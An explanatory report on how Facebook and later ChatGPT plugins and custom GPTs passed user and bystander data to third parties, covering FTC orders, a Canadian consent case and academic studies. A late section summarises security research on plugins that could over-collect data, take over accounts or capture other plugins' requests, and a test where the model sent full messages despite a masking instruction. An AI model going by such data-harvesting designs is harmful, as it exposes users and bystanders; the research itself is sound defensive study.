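Together, the first two clauses end an app's access to data unless its developer justifies it every year. Previously, access continued unless somebody objected. Suppose that Ana's reminder app has access to her birthday and her photos. The developer can explain that the app uses her birthday to send reminders, but if the developer has no use to list for the photos, Facebook must stop supplying them. The yearly requirement is a good remedy for careless over-collection of the kind that surprised Facebook's staff in 2013.

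Certification is less effective against a developer who lies, because a certificate is still the developer's own statement, as were the deletion certificates from Kogan and Nix. If Kogan had needed to state a purpose in 2014, he could have written "academic research".

Only clause c could expose a false statement, but the order leaves most of the method to Facebook. It doesn't set the proportion of developers that Facebook must audit, or require anyone to inspect the servers where a developer keeps its copies of the data. Facebook could scan its own records carefully and still miss a sale of data between two other companies.

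Clause d rules out anything like the $250,000 threshold as a basis for penalties. It is also easier to enforce than a general duty to be fair, because an inspector can compare how Facebook treated similar violations by developers who differed in value to the company.

Other parts of the order make such comparisons possible. Facebook must record which data fields it opened to each developer, how, and on what dates. It must create these records for twenty years and keep each one for five. With such records, Facebook would have had less to estimate in 2018. If Facebook confirms that a developer has probably misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report the incident to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days, but this part of the order does not require it to tell the users.

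The assessor is also in a stronger position than under the 2012 order. Facebook must disclose all material facts, and the assessor has to identify weaknesses, cite the evidence for each finding and avoid relying mainly on what managers say. Every report now goes to the FTC within ten days of completion. Facebook can remove an assessor only if a majority of a special committee of independent directors agrees. Zuckerberg, as chief executive, must personally certify compliance with the privacy programme every quarter and with the whole order every year. He may rely on reports from his staff, so his certification is better evidence of whether he knew of a problem than of whether one existed.

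### Friends and portability

Two exceptions in the order directly affect bystanders. One is in Part II. Before Facebook shares a user's restricted information with a developer in a way that materially exceeds the user's privacy settings, it must explain what it will share and with whom, and obtain the user's express consent. Facebook does not need this consent when another user starts the sharing, provided that the other user is authorised to see the information and the sharing does not materially exceed the owner's settings.

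If Ben lets only friends see his birthday, and his friend Ana connects an app that requests it, whether Facebook must ask Ben's permission depends on what "friends" means. On one reading, the sharing exceeds his setting because the app's developer is not his friend, so Facebook must ask him. On another, Ben has given Ana the information and she is just using a tool to read it. The FTC has objected since its first case that a "friends" setting leads people to expect that apps are shut out, which supports the first reading. Facebook could change that expectation, though, by renaming the setting "friends and the apps they use". Ana's sharing would then stay within Ben's settings, and Facebook would not have to ask him.

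The 2012 order contained the same exception. Facebook kept supplying friends' data to ordinary apps for more than two and a half years under that order, but the U.S. Department of Justice did not charge it with breaking Part II. The charges under the order concerned misleading statements and a poor privacy programme. The complaint gives no reason for leaving out a Part II charge, but the exception is a plausible one.

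The design of version 2 is now Ben's main protection. The order requires Facebook to carry out a privacy review before it changes a product and to describe the change honestly, but it doesn't forbid Facebook from giving apps access to friends' data again.

The other exception is in the definition of "Covered Third Party", to which most of the rules apply. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved a definition that excludes anyone who receives data through a transfer that a user starts under "a data portability protocol or standard". Data portability means that people can move their information from one service to another. The consent rule in Part II, the yearly certificates, the access records and the incident reports do not apply to these transfers. The general ban on misleading users still applies, because it refers simply to "third parties".

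This exception was new in 2019. The order gives no reason for it, but a sensible one would be that Facebook could make leaving difficult if a rival social network needed its approval every year to receive the data of departing users. The exception therefore partly answers the competition objection.

The exception leaves bystanders less protected, because one person's account contains information about other people. Ana's messages, photos and contacts all contain information about Ben, and the definition does not separate her data from his. If she starts a transfer that includes both, the developer rules do not apply to the receiving company for any of that data. The order also does not specify which protocols count. An AI company that invited people to transfer their Facebook data this way could benefit from the exception as much as a social network could.

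### Suspensions, inactive apps and the 2023 proposal

Facebook began investigating its developers in March 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company lacked an organised system for tracking the data it had released and could not establish where most of it had gone or how anyone had used it. In September 2019 Facebook announced that it had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers. It said that many were still in testing and that a suspension did not necessarily mean an app had threatened anyone, so the total is a poor measure of misuse. A company that investigates years after releasing data can remove an app's access but can do little about copies already made.

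In April 2018 Facebook also announced a more preventive control, under which apps would stop receiving a person's restricted data if that person had not used the app for 90 days. Apps could keep the data they already had. The rule suited the way people behave, since many install an app, use it briefly and then forget about it.

The cut-off did not always work. According to the FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order*, Facebook kept sending some users' data to expired apps from the feature's launch until June 2020, although it told people otherwise on its settings page, in its help centre and in its data policy. Facebook itself disclosed the fault in July 2020 and said it had fixed it the day after finding it. It estimated from recent months of data that about 5,000 developers had continued to receive information, and said it had seen no evidence that they received anything beyond what people had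 originally permitted.

This was a smaller failure than the release of friends' data, and there is no sign that Facebook intended it. But it went unnoticed for about two years, while the company was under intense scrutiny over developers' access to user data. An automatic limit was a better control than a promise from developers, but Facebook still needed to test it regularly with inactive accounts to check that the data had stopped.

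The FTC treated the episode as a violation and in May 2023 proposed to tighten the order. It also reported that the independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which suggests that the stronger assessor rules had some effect. The proposal's limits on profiting from the data of people under 18 drew the most attention. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, the proposal would also prevent Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses.

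The FTC proposed extra checks on developers whose apps have access to more than basic details such as a name, user ID and profile picture. Facebook would have to send those developers more detailed questionnaires, ask for evidence such as the results of security tests, follow up on suspicious answers, and audit a larger share of them by hand. These measures address the main weakness of the 2019 rules, their reliance on what developers say about themselves. The proposal keeps the exceptions for portability and for sharing that another user starts.

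None of this had taken effect by the autumn of 2026. Meta's lawyer told the commissioners at a hearing in November 2024 that the company disputes the FTC's facts (FTC, 2024). MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data* reports that a Meta spokesperson had called the proposal a "political stunt" and that Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner, had doubts about the agency's authority to make the changes.

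The legal argument has mostly been about who may change the settlement. Meta contends that only the court can, because a judge approved it. The government's answer, which MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026) quotes, is that Meta negotiated under a law that lets the FTC modify its own orders, with review by an appeals court afterwards. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) and later coverage give the sequence:

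- In November 2023 Judge Timothy Kelly refused to stop the FTC. Meta appealed, and also filed a separate suit on constitutional grounds.
- In January 2025 the FTC concluded, in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), that it did have the power to modify settlements of this kind.
- In May 2025 an appeals court reversed Kelly's decision and sent the case back to him. Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) explains that he could now consider Meta's challenge.
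- Both sides filed new arguments between February and May 2026. The constitutional suit remained on hold.
- In November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still telling the judge that his court alone had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

New Mexico also sued over the Cambridge Analytica affair, and in September 2026 a jury found that Facebook had deceived people from 2010 to 2021 about who had access to their information. The jury counted nearly 44 million violations of state consumer law. The following month, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach*, 2026). That is about $570 per violation and five times the federal penalty, although the case covered users in only one state.

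The judge could have ordered Meta to pay up to $219.5 billion, according to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026). New Mexico had asked for $35 to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion. Mathew found that Zuckerberg knew people did not understand their privacy settings and took advantage of their confusion. The case also concerned Meta's statements about harmful content, so not all of the sum relates to apps. Still, a jury has now heard evidence about what Facebook told users about access to their data, which did not happen in the federal cases settled in 2012 and 2019.

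## The Canadian court case on consent by users' friends

The American cases left open whether one user's permission can cover a friend's data. The FTC accused Cambridge Analytica of lying to people who installed the quiz app, and the two federal orders dealt mainly with what Facebook told users and how it supervised developers. Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner argued in court that Facebook had needed the friends' own consent and never obtained it. A judge ruled for Facebook in 2023. Rennie (2024), writing for all three judges on the Federal Court of Appeal panel, reversed that decision, and Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada.

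### The Canadian numbers

The case began with a complaint in March 2018. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated with British Columbia's regulator and reported the findings in *Joint investigation of Facebook, Inc. by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2019). Facebook told the investigators that 272 people in Canada had installed the quiz app, which might have collected data on about 622,000 people there.

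According to Gowling WLG's *Privacy commissioners release report on Facebook investigation, announce plan for court action*, the 622,000 Canadians are part of the 87 million people affected worldwide, so they include Canadians whose friends installed the app in other countries. Worldwide, the app reached about 290 people per installer. At that rate, the 272 Canadian installers would account for roughly 79,000 people, so most of the 622,000 were probably friends of installers abroad. Rennie's statement that the 272 installations enabled the disclosure of more than 600,000 Canadians' data is therefore misleading, because it implies almost 2,300 friends per installer, which is far too many. Like the 87 million, the Canadian figure is an upper estimate.

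Very few of the affected Canadians had any say, since fewer than one in two thousand had installed the app and seen its permission screen.

The regulators concluded that Facebook had broken Canadian law. Facebook denied this and refused to follow their recommendations, according to CityNews' *Facebook broke Canada's privacy laws, watchdogs say* (2019). The Commissioner could not order the company to comply and applied to the Federal Court in February 2020.

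### Consent and safeguards under PIPEDA

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. The case concerns two of its duties.

One requirement is meaningful consent. A business needs a person's knowledge and consent before it collects, uses or discloses information about them, and it must make a reasonable effort to explain the purposes in terms they can reasonably understand. Under section 6.1, which Parliament added in 2015, consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect the person to understand the "nature, purpose and consequences" of what they are agreeing to.

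PIPEDA lets one person consent for another, but its examples are a legal guardian and someone with power of attorney, and Ana is neither. Facebook argued that Ben had consented for himself. To open an account, he had to accept terms explaining that his friends could share his information with apps, and Facebook gave him settings to prevent it. The dispute was therefore about whether Ben could consent, when he joined Facebook, to sharing his information with any app Ana might install years later.

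The other duty is to protect personal information with safeguards that suit its sensitivity, including safeguards against unauthorised access, disclosure and use. A business can meet this duty and still suffer a leak, so the Commissioner had to show both that Kogan had misused the data and that Facebook's safeguards were inadequate.

### The 2023 ruling for Facebook

Justice Manson of the Federal Court dismissed the Commissioner's case mainly for lack of evidence. The court had Facebook's policies and pictures of its settings pages, but no testimony from users about what they had understood and no expert evidence on what Facebook could have done differently. The Commissioner had also not used the power to compel evidence from Facebook. Manson described this as an "evidentiary vacuum" and would not guess which pages a user would read or find discouraging.

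The Commissioner did have one striking piece of evidence, a Facebook statistic that in 2013, 46 percent of app developers had not reviewed the platform's policy or terms since launching their apps. Manson thought it insignificant.

The judge held that Facebook's duty to safeguard user data ended once it passed the data to an app. Even if the duty continued, he found too little evidence that Facebook's contracts and enforcement were inadequate, and he thought a company could generally expect its business partners to act honestly. He was also reluctant to extend the law's reach because it applies equally to a local bank, a car dealership and a large social media company.

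The ruling was cautious, and the complaint about missing evidence was partly justified, since the regulator had spent a year investigating. But Manson did not consider the friends separately from the installers. Facebook's materials were enough to show, without testimony from users, that it had treated the two groups very differently.

### The friends on appeal

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in September 2024. Rennie held that consent under PIPEDA depends on what a reasonable person would have understood. The reasonable person is a legal standard, not an average of real users, so a judge has to work out that person's view from everyday experience and the circumstances, and testimony from a few Facebook users could not have settled the question.

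He then asked whether each person whose data Facebook disclosed had consented. Installers saw a permission screen with a link to the app's privacy policy, but their friends did not. Facebook relied on each app's policy to explain how the app would use people's data, and Ben had no practical way to read the policy of an app he did not know Ana had installed.

That left Facebook's general Data Policy, which Ben had supposedly read when he joined. In it, Facebook warned that an app could ask his friends for permission to share things he had shared with them, and gave the example of a music app that shows people what their friends are listening to. Facebook also promised that an app could use his information only in connection with the friend who gave permission.

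Rennie found two faults with treating this as consent. First, the wording was too broad for Ben to know which app would receive his data, when, or why, so he could not know what he was agreeing to. Second, if Ben had agreed to anything, it was to uses like the music app. Kogan used friends' likes to score voters for a political consultancy, which had nothing to do with improving a quiz for the person who took it.

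The first objection applies even to honest apps, such as Ana's birthday reminder app, while the second applies only to apps that misuse data. Facebook could reply that Ben might have expected birthday reminders, since they are much like the music example. But he still would not have known that this developer had his birthday, and he had no opportunity to refuse.

Social apps would still be possible if they had to get Ben's consent. Version 2 of the Graph API let friends use an app together as long as each of them joined it, so no one had to consent on a friend's behalf.

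### The installers on appeal

Facebook had a stronger case that users who installed an app had consented, because they had approved a specific request from that app. Rennie nevertheless found that they had not given meaningful consent.

He relied heavily on how Facebook presented its terms. The Terms of Service ran to about 4,500 words and the Data Policy to another 9,100, and accepting the first document counted as having read the second. Zuckerberg had told the U.S. Senate that he imagined most people did not read them in full. Users also could not negotiate the terms, and many privacy settings allowed sharing by default.

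The judge then asked whether a reasonable person would have understood the risk of downloading a personality quiz. Facebook had told users that it did not control outside apps and that they should read the apps' policies. It had not warned them that a developer might ignore those policies and sell their data. In his view, users would have expected Facebook to have strong measures against such developers.

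The part of the judgment about installers is less convincing than the part about friends. It is hard to see how an installer could consent to a developer breaking the rules, or what a useful warning would have looked like. A warning that some developers may lie would apply to every app store and would not help a user choose between two quizzes. The misconduct seems to fit better under safeguards, where the issue is what Facebook did to prevent it.

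Rennie also wrote that consent requires an active choice, "not choice by default". PIPEDA is less strict. It allows implied consent for less sensitive information, and one of its examples is a box that people tick to stop a business from giving out their name and address. Anyone who leaves the box blank has consented. Facebook's setting for friends' apps worked similarly, but it covered far more than names and addresses and was much harder to find.

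### Facebook's other defences

Facebook's most sympathetic argument was that the Commissioner had already accepted its approach. After an investigation in 2008 and 2009, the Commissioner recommended that Facebook stop giving apps data about people who had not installed them. The Commissioner then dropped the recommendation, partly because many apps were social by nature and partly because Facebook had proposed the new permission screen. In September 2010, the Commissioner wrote that Facebook had met its commitments.

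Rennie said that he understood the argument and that officials should avoid such categorical statements about changing technology. But the same letter had encouraged Facebook to keep improving its oversight of developers. He also held that the court had to judge Facebook's conduct afresh, and that an equivocal statement from a decade earlier could not stop the Commissioner from enforcing the law. That seems right for Ben, because a letter between a regulator and a company does not amount to his consent. The letter would be a better reason for leniency if a court were setting a fine.

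The history also reflects badly on the regulator, which identified the problem with friends' data about five years before Kogan's survey but then accepted a permission screen that the friends would never see.

Facebook also argued that nobody could read the privacy policy of every app on its platform, which had 41 million apps by 2013. Rennie accepted that this might be true but called it a problem of Facebook's own making. He compared the company to a bar or other business that invites customers in for profit and then complains that too many came for it to control. Even without reading every policy, Facebook could have looked more closely at the apps that gave it cause for concern. Its own witness described requests for unnecessary data as "red flags". Facebook refused such a request from Kogan in 2014 but made no further inquiries about his app.

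The company pointed out that it had taken about six million enforcement actions against apps between 2012 and 2018. It did not disclose the reasons for them, so the court could not tell how many concerned privacy.

Facebook's last defence on safeguards was that it could rely on developers to honour their contracts. Rennie only partly agreed, because a dishonest developer will not keep a promise. He concluded that Facebook had breached its duty by failing to adequately monitor apps and enforce its rules.

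His reasoning on this last point is not entirely clear. He agreed with Manson that the duty covers how a business handles data internally, not what happens after release, and he treated Facebook's slow response to the scandal only as background. But monitoring whether apps follow privacy rules must largely mean watching what they do with data they have already received. The two are consistent if Facebook's duty was to check developers before each new release of data and to stop supplying those it had reason to distrust. The judgment doesn't set out how much checking would have been enough.

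### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The Court of Appeal declared that Facebook had broken the law between 2013 and 2015 but ordered no changes to its practices. Facebook said it had since fixed the problems, and the judges did not have enough evidence to decide what a useful order would now require. They gave the two sides 90 days to report whether they could agree on an order. The court later suspended its decision while Facebook sought a further appeal.

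All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada heard the appeal in *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* on 19 March 2026 and reserved judgment. No decision had appeared by early December. CIPPIC (2026), a public-interest law clinic that took part in the hearing, thought the judges were receptive to its argument that PIPEDA protects a right to privacy and does not balance it against an equal right of businesses to use data. The clinic was arguing for that position, so its impression is weak evidence of how the court will rule.

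According to Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*, the judges have to decide what meaningful consent requires and how far a business must monitor the third parties that receive its data. They could rule differently on the two questions, or uphold the finding about users' friends and reject the one about the people who installed the app.

If the court upholds the finding about friends, a platform in Canada could not rely on a general clause in its sign-up terms to give apps data about people who never dealt with those apps. It would need those people's own informed consent or have to withhold their data. In an interview for *Canadian privacy commissioner eyes fines, consent changes in Facebook case* (Swift, 2026), Commissioner Philippe Dufresne discussed fines and changes to consent as possible next steps if Facebook loses.

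The effect of a win for Facebook would depend on the court's reasons. The court might agree with Manson that the Commissioner brought too little evidence. That would leave open whether users' friends had consented, and regulators would know to call users and experts as witnesses in future cases. Or the court might hold that sign-up terms and an opt-out setting are enough. Ben's acceptance of the terms would then cover apps he had never heard of, and Facebook's old design would have been lawful in this respect.

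A ruling for the Commissioner on safeguards would establish that a platform must do more than collect promises from developers, though it might leave later cases to decide how much checking is required. A ruling for Facebook could allow a platform to rely on its contracts until it learns of a violation, which is roughly what Facebook did with Kogan.

Parliament may replace the law before the ruling has much effect. Bill C-36, introduced by the government in June 2026, would repeal the privacy part of PIPEDA. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) explains that valid consent would require a plain-language account of the purposes, the foreseeable consequences and the third parties who will receive the information. Facebook could not have given Ben that account when he joined, because some of the apps that later received his data did not yet exist.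 The bill would also allow penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater. Its details could still change.

### How much depends on Facebook

Rennie tied parts of his reasoning to Facebook's business. He wrote that a company that earns money by gathering information for advertisers has no natural limit on how much it wants, whereas a car dealership's needs are limited and easy to understand. A platform with short terms, protective default settings and a few dozen carefully chosen apps could use this reasoning to argue that the users who installed them had given meaningful consent and that its safeguards were adequate.

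The finding about friends depends much less on these details. It would apply to any service that releases a person's data without telling them who will receive it or why, however the service makes its money. Ben had at least accepted Facebook's terms, but someone whose words are in another person's message thread may have no account with the service, in which case the service can't even cite a sign-up policy as evidence of consent.

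## ChatGPT plugins and custom GPTs: what studies of their data collection found

Most of the evidence on the first two generations of ChatGPT extensions comes from academics. They downloaded the files in which developers described their own software, and in a few cases they also tested the software. They lacked the powers of the regulators and courts that learned about Facebook's apps from internal documents, seized computers and sworn testimony.

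The first third-party apps for ChatGPT were plugins, which linked it to outside services such as the travel site Kayak. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI opened a plugin store to selected users in March 2023 and to all subscribers of the paid ChatGPT Plus in May. OpenAI stopped accepting new plugins that November and moved on to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can tailor without programming by supplying instructions, reference files and tools.

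Most custom GPTs use only tools that OpenAI supplies, such as web browsing and image generation. A GPT that needs another company's service uses an Action, which does what a plugin used to do. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) found Actions in 4.6 percent of the roughly 119,000 GPTs they collected in May 2024, or about 5,500 GPTs. Judging by web addresses, 82.9 percent of the Actions came from someone other than the GPT's creator.

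### What developers declared and what users saw

To list a plugin, a developer gave OpenAI a short file called a manifest. It contained the plugin's name, description, logo, contact address and a link to a legal document, all of which users could see. It also contained the plugin's login settings and the location of its API specification. OpenAI told developers to keep the login settings and API details from users.

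The creator of a custom GPT wrote a name, a description and some sample prompts. Each Action needed its own specification and a link to a privacy policy, but the GPT itself needed no policy. Wu and colleagues point out that users who wanted to know where their data went had to read the policy of every Action in the GPT, and that ChatGPT did not show them which Actions it contained.

On Facebook, Ana at least saw a list of the kinds of data an app requested. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT users agreed to requests without first seeing the specific data they contained.

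### How a written field becomes a request

An Action's specification follows OpenAPI, a common format for documenting APIs. For each request the service accepts, the developer lists the fields, usually with each field's type, whether it is required, and a one-sentence description. ChatGPT loads all of this into the model's context when someone starts using the GPT, and the model uses the descriptions to fill in the fields of a tool call.

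Kayak's plugin, for example, had a request called "searchFlights". Its developers described one field as the origin of the flight and noted that it "Will be approximated if not specified". The model could therefore write a request when a user typed "flights to Rome on Friday", even though the user hadn't named a departure city.

These descriptions partly fill the role of Facebook's permissions. A Facebook developer could collect only the kinds of data that the Graph API offered, but the developer of an Action can create a field for anything a person might type. Wu and colleagues gathered 40,261 descriptions, and those for location alone ranged from "city, state (Required)" to a French phrase for the name of a municipality.

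Some developers asked for users' original messages. Carrillo and colleagues found one who did so through a field called "original_text", saying it was to improve the service. The developer added that names and other sensitive details should be replaced with asterisks, apparently assuming that the model or ChatGPT would do this.

### Four studies and their methods

Four studies examined plugins and Actions closely. All of their data dates from 2023 and 2024, though two of them came out later.

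| Study | Sample | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Iqbal and colleagues | 268 plugins, June 2023 | Read the manifests and specifications by hand and tried out the suspicious plugins |
| Yan and colleagues | 1,038 plugins, November 2023 to April 2024 | Checked legal links and sent requests to plugins' APIs from outside ChatGPT |
| Wu and colleagues | 4,592 Actions, May 2024 | Used a language model to sort the fields and compare them with privacy policies |
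| Carrillo and colleagues | 44,102 fields from 5,286 GPTs, mostly from spring 2024 or an existing dataset | Trained a program to sort the fields, compared them with policies, and watched the traffic to three test services |

The samples could be so large because specifications are easy to collect and compare. But a specification contains only what a developer requested. An optional phone number field may stay empty in nearly every conversation, and a harmless-looking field called "notes" may receive a diagnosis. To learn what the model sends, researchers have to run a service and record what arrives, and only Carrillo and colleagues did this to study personal data. None of the four studies could trace the data after it reached a service.

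### Excess collection

Almost half of the Actions in Wu and colleagues' sample had fields for five or more types of data, and a fifth had ten or more. The researchers checked 2,013 of the language model's decisions by hand and found about 92 percent correct.

Some Actions broke OpenAI's rule against collecting passwords and API keys. Of the GPTs with Actions, 9.1 percent included one that requested a security credential, most often an API key (6.1 percent) and rarely a password (0.7 percent). A task manager called Cax TaskPal asked users for their username and password, saying it needed them for OAuth, even though OAuth makes sharing a password unnecessary.

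Carrillo and colleagues classified about 35 percent of the fields in their sample as personal or sensitive. A third of those fields held only a web address or a language setting, which are often harmless. Another third could take in a user's whole message or conversation, which is more worrying because it can contain anything. The remaining 5,248 included 779 fields for passwords, 654 for email addresses and 98 for medical history. GPTs that requested a résumé had hosted about 970,000 conversations in total, though not all of these would have sent a résumé.

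Showing that an app collects too much data requires comparing the data with the app's task, because a count of fields includes data the app needs, such as an email address for a résumé builder. Wu and colleagues made this comparison for Healthy Chef, a recipe GPT with two Actions. The recipe service Spoonacular received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. An advertising service called Adzedek received the user's entire query, including health details.

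Suppose Ana tells such a GPT that Ben is coming to dinner and has diabetes. The recipe service might need a request for a low-sugar meal. The advertising service would receive a sentence about Ben's illness, even though he is again not the one using the app.

Healthy Chef's data collection resembles the over-collection that surprised Facebook's staff in 2013, but on a smaller scale. Installing one app on Facebook could expose all of a person's friends, whereas an Action can only receive what is in the model's context, which in these GPTs was mostly what the user had typed. An Action therefore exposes fewer bystanders, although it may reveal more detail about them. Sometimes a GPT's purpose was to find information about other people. Carrillo and colleagues describe one for looking up other people's social media histories, which requested their names and phone numbers.

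### What the model sent in a live test

To test whether ChatGPT sent the data that Actions requested, Carrillo and colleagues built three small services, each modelled on an Action from their sample, that printed the data they received.

The first was a weather service with one field for location. The model copied the location exactly as the user typed it. When the user gave none, the model omitted the field or left it empty, and the researchers saw no sign that ChatGPT had worked out a location from the internet connection.

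For the second, they used the "original_text" field with its request to mask names. The model sent the full message with the personal details intact. When they removed the field, the model sent no conversation text.

The third copied a résumé builder called LeetCV, with fields including contact details, salary and past jobs. The model filled every field it could from the user's message and left the others blank.

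The test supports the larger counts, because it suggests that the model will generally send any information that a developer requests and the user has mentioned. It also shows that a written instruction to mask a field didn't protect the data as well as leaving the field out would have. But three services are a very small sample, and a newer model might follow the masking instruction. The results also don't show what happens when an Action requires a login.

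The finding is fairly encouraging for a platform. OpenAI could read a specification before approving it and reject a field that asks for the whole conversation. It could also show users the outgoing request and let them edit it, as Carrillo and colleagues recommend. Facebook had no equivalent step, since Ana's app could request her friends' data at any time, without her there to see the request.

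### Policies that nobody checked

Facebook checked only that an app's link to its privacy policy worked, and many plugins would have failed even that check. Yan and colleagues followed the legal links of all 1,038 plugins and sorted the results:

| Where the link led | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Nowhere they could reach | 271 |
| An unrelated page, often a company's website | 118 |
| Terms of service | 391 |
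| A privacy policy | 116 |
| Another legal document | 142 |

Only about one in nine plugins linked to a dedicated privacy policy, though some terms of service may also have covered privacy. OpenAI had not specified what the linked document should contain. Some links may have worked at first and stopped working later, so a single check when the plugin was submitted would not have caught every broken link.

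Actions' privacy policy links worked more often, but the content they led to was not much better. Wu and colleagues could download policies for 94 percent of the Actions, but nearly 39 percent of the policies appeared more than once. Of those that recurred most, a third belonged to a company such as Google or GitHub whose service the Action used, 27 percent were empty, and about 5 percent were OpenAI's own policy. A few links led to a tracking pixel, an invisible image that websites use to monitor visitors. All of these would have passed Facebook's link test. Carrillo and colleagues also found 142 links to the Canadian government's website, apparently because creators had cited the text of a law instead of a policy.

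Both teams then compared the policies with the data that the Actions requested. Wu and colleagues found that only 5.8 percent of Actions had policies that matched all of their data collection, although almost half had policies that covered more than half of it. Carrillo and colleagues found full disclosure for 792 GPTs, or 15 percent.

The lower figure is too harsh in some ways. It counts every type of data, including data that developers have no duty to disclose, such as the name of a football team sent to a sports app. The language model that made the comparison also erred towards reporting mismatches, and when people checked those it reported, about one in seven was wrong.

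The 15 percent figure overstates disclosure, because 753 of those 792 GPTs requested no personal information and their creators had nothing to disclose. Of the roughly 3,900 GPTs that did request some, only 39, or 1 percent, had complete policies. The standard was strict, since a policy had to mention each type of data, and a general statement such as "we may collect your personal information" counted as partial disclosure. Still, about 38 percent of all the GPTs had no usable policy or one that mentioned none of the relevant data.

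The user of a GPT was in a somewhat similar position to the friends in the Canadian case, because the user had chosen the GPT but not the advertising service inside it. Even a complete and honest policy from that service would not have helped much if the user had no reason to look for it.

### One outside service in many GPTs

Adzedek was one of several services that creators added to GPTs for their own purposes. Wu and colleagues found AdIntelli, the most common advertising Action, in 3.5 percent of the GPTs with Actions, or roughly 190. It received the GPT's name and description, along with keywords from the conversation. Another Action, called "Analytics to improve this assistant", collected search queries. The most widespread Action was webPilot, a web browsing service, which appeared in about 6 percent of the GPTs with Actions.

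About one in ten of the GPTs with Actions had more than one, and Carrillo and colleagues found almost the same proportion. The model reads the specifications of all the Actions in a GPT in one context, so details that a user gives for one Action can end up in a request to another, as happened with Healthy Chef.

Nearly 2 percent of the GPTs with Actions contained "OpenAI Profile", an example from OpenAI's editor for creating GPTs, and a few contained a demonstration Action for a fictional pet shop. Wu and colleagues suspect that creators left these in without noticing, and that many creators were not experienced programmers. The examples were harmless, but their presence suggests that nobody had checked what each Action in these GPTs was for.

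Facebook banned developers from passing user data to advertisers, but it could not see when they broke the ban. With GPTs, ChatGPT sent the data directly to the advertising service rather than through the GPT's creator, so OpenAI could have recorded every request and blocked any it objected to. By the time of the crawl, however, OpenAI had dropped its restriction on advertising in GPTs.

The same service in 190 GPTs could in principle link one person's questions about recipes, travel and legal matters, but only if it could recognise that person. Kogan's app had the permanent Facebook User ID. OpenAI gave plugins only identifiers that expired within a day and did not carry over between chats, according to Iqbal and colleagues, and Carrillo and colleagues saw no linking identifier in their three tests. If a user types the same email address into two GPTs, however, an advertiser present in both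 can use it to recognise them. The studies show that such tracking was possible, but none of them observed a service doing it.

### Possible attacks and weak authentication

Iqbal and colleagues studied plugins as a security problem, asking how users, plugins and the platform could each harm the others. They listed possible attacks, drawing on those already known from the web and phones, and looked for plugins with the capabilities those attacks required. They revised the list as they found new possibilities or ruled out old ones.

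Of the 268 plugins, 35 could have collected more user data than they needed, 27 could have taken over a user's account with another service, and 12 could have captured requests meant for a different plugin. ChatSSHPlug, a plugin for managing servers, asked users for their password or private key, and its developer could have used either to log in to their machines.

These counts cover what plugins could do, whether because of malice, carelessness or OpenAI's design of the system. The researchers did not accuse any developer of an attack. They decided against submitting a malicious plugin because real users might have installed it. The study therefore does not measure how well OpenAI's review worked.

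Yan and colleagues tested whether plugins' APIs would respond to requests from outside ChatGPT. OpenAI required developers to place each plugin's manifest at a standard web address so that ChatGPT could find it. The researchers were able to open the manifests of 368 plugins at these addresses. They used the details in the manifests to send requests, and 173 plugins returned valid information.

Of the 173 open APIs, 141 are hard to judge because their manifests required no login, and an open API that only provides something like a weather forecast does no harm to users. The other 32 are clear failures because their developers had set up a login. Of these, 24 responded without it, and 8 responded once the researchers included a token they had found in the manifest. The study doesn't report how many of the open APIs held personal data.

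OpenAI thanked Iqbal and colleagues but said the issues posed no security risk to the platform. It acknowledged Yan and colleagues' findings but said they were out of scope. Both answers are defensible if "the platform" means only OpenAI's own systems, since the weak APIs ran on other companies' servers. Facebook had made a similar distinction between its own systems and those of outside developers, and its users' data got out through the developers. Some developers fixed their plugins, but when Yan and colleagues repeated the test in April 2024, 111 of the 173 still responded.

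### What replaced plugins, and measurements from 2026

That repeat test took place on 9 April 2024, the plugin store's last day. Yan and colleagues found that 417 of the 1,038 plugins remained available as custom GPTs in the GPT Store, and 41 of those still had APIs that responded to requests from outsiders.

OpenAI introduced the current ChatGPT apps in October 2025 and opened their directory that December. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) crawled the directory for *Confused ChatGPT* and found that it grew from 122 apps to 888 by early May 2026. Apps that a user brings into the same chat still share a context, as Actions in the same GPT did. The 2024 figures for fields and policies don't necessarily apply to these apps, which have different developers and rules.

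Newer studies mostly cover Model Context Protocol servers in general, not just the ones behind ChatGPT's apps. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) comes closest to the earlier work on data collection. It reports privacy leaks in 260 of 2,153 servers for developer tools (about 12 percent) on one marketplace, MCP Market. Anyone can list a server on such marketplaces, so the rate for apps in OpenAI's directory may be quite different.

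*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 published tools, which found that the share of usage going to tools that change something, rather than look it up, rose from 27 percent to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026. A study that only classifies data fields would miss much of what such tools can do.

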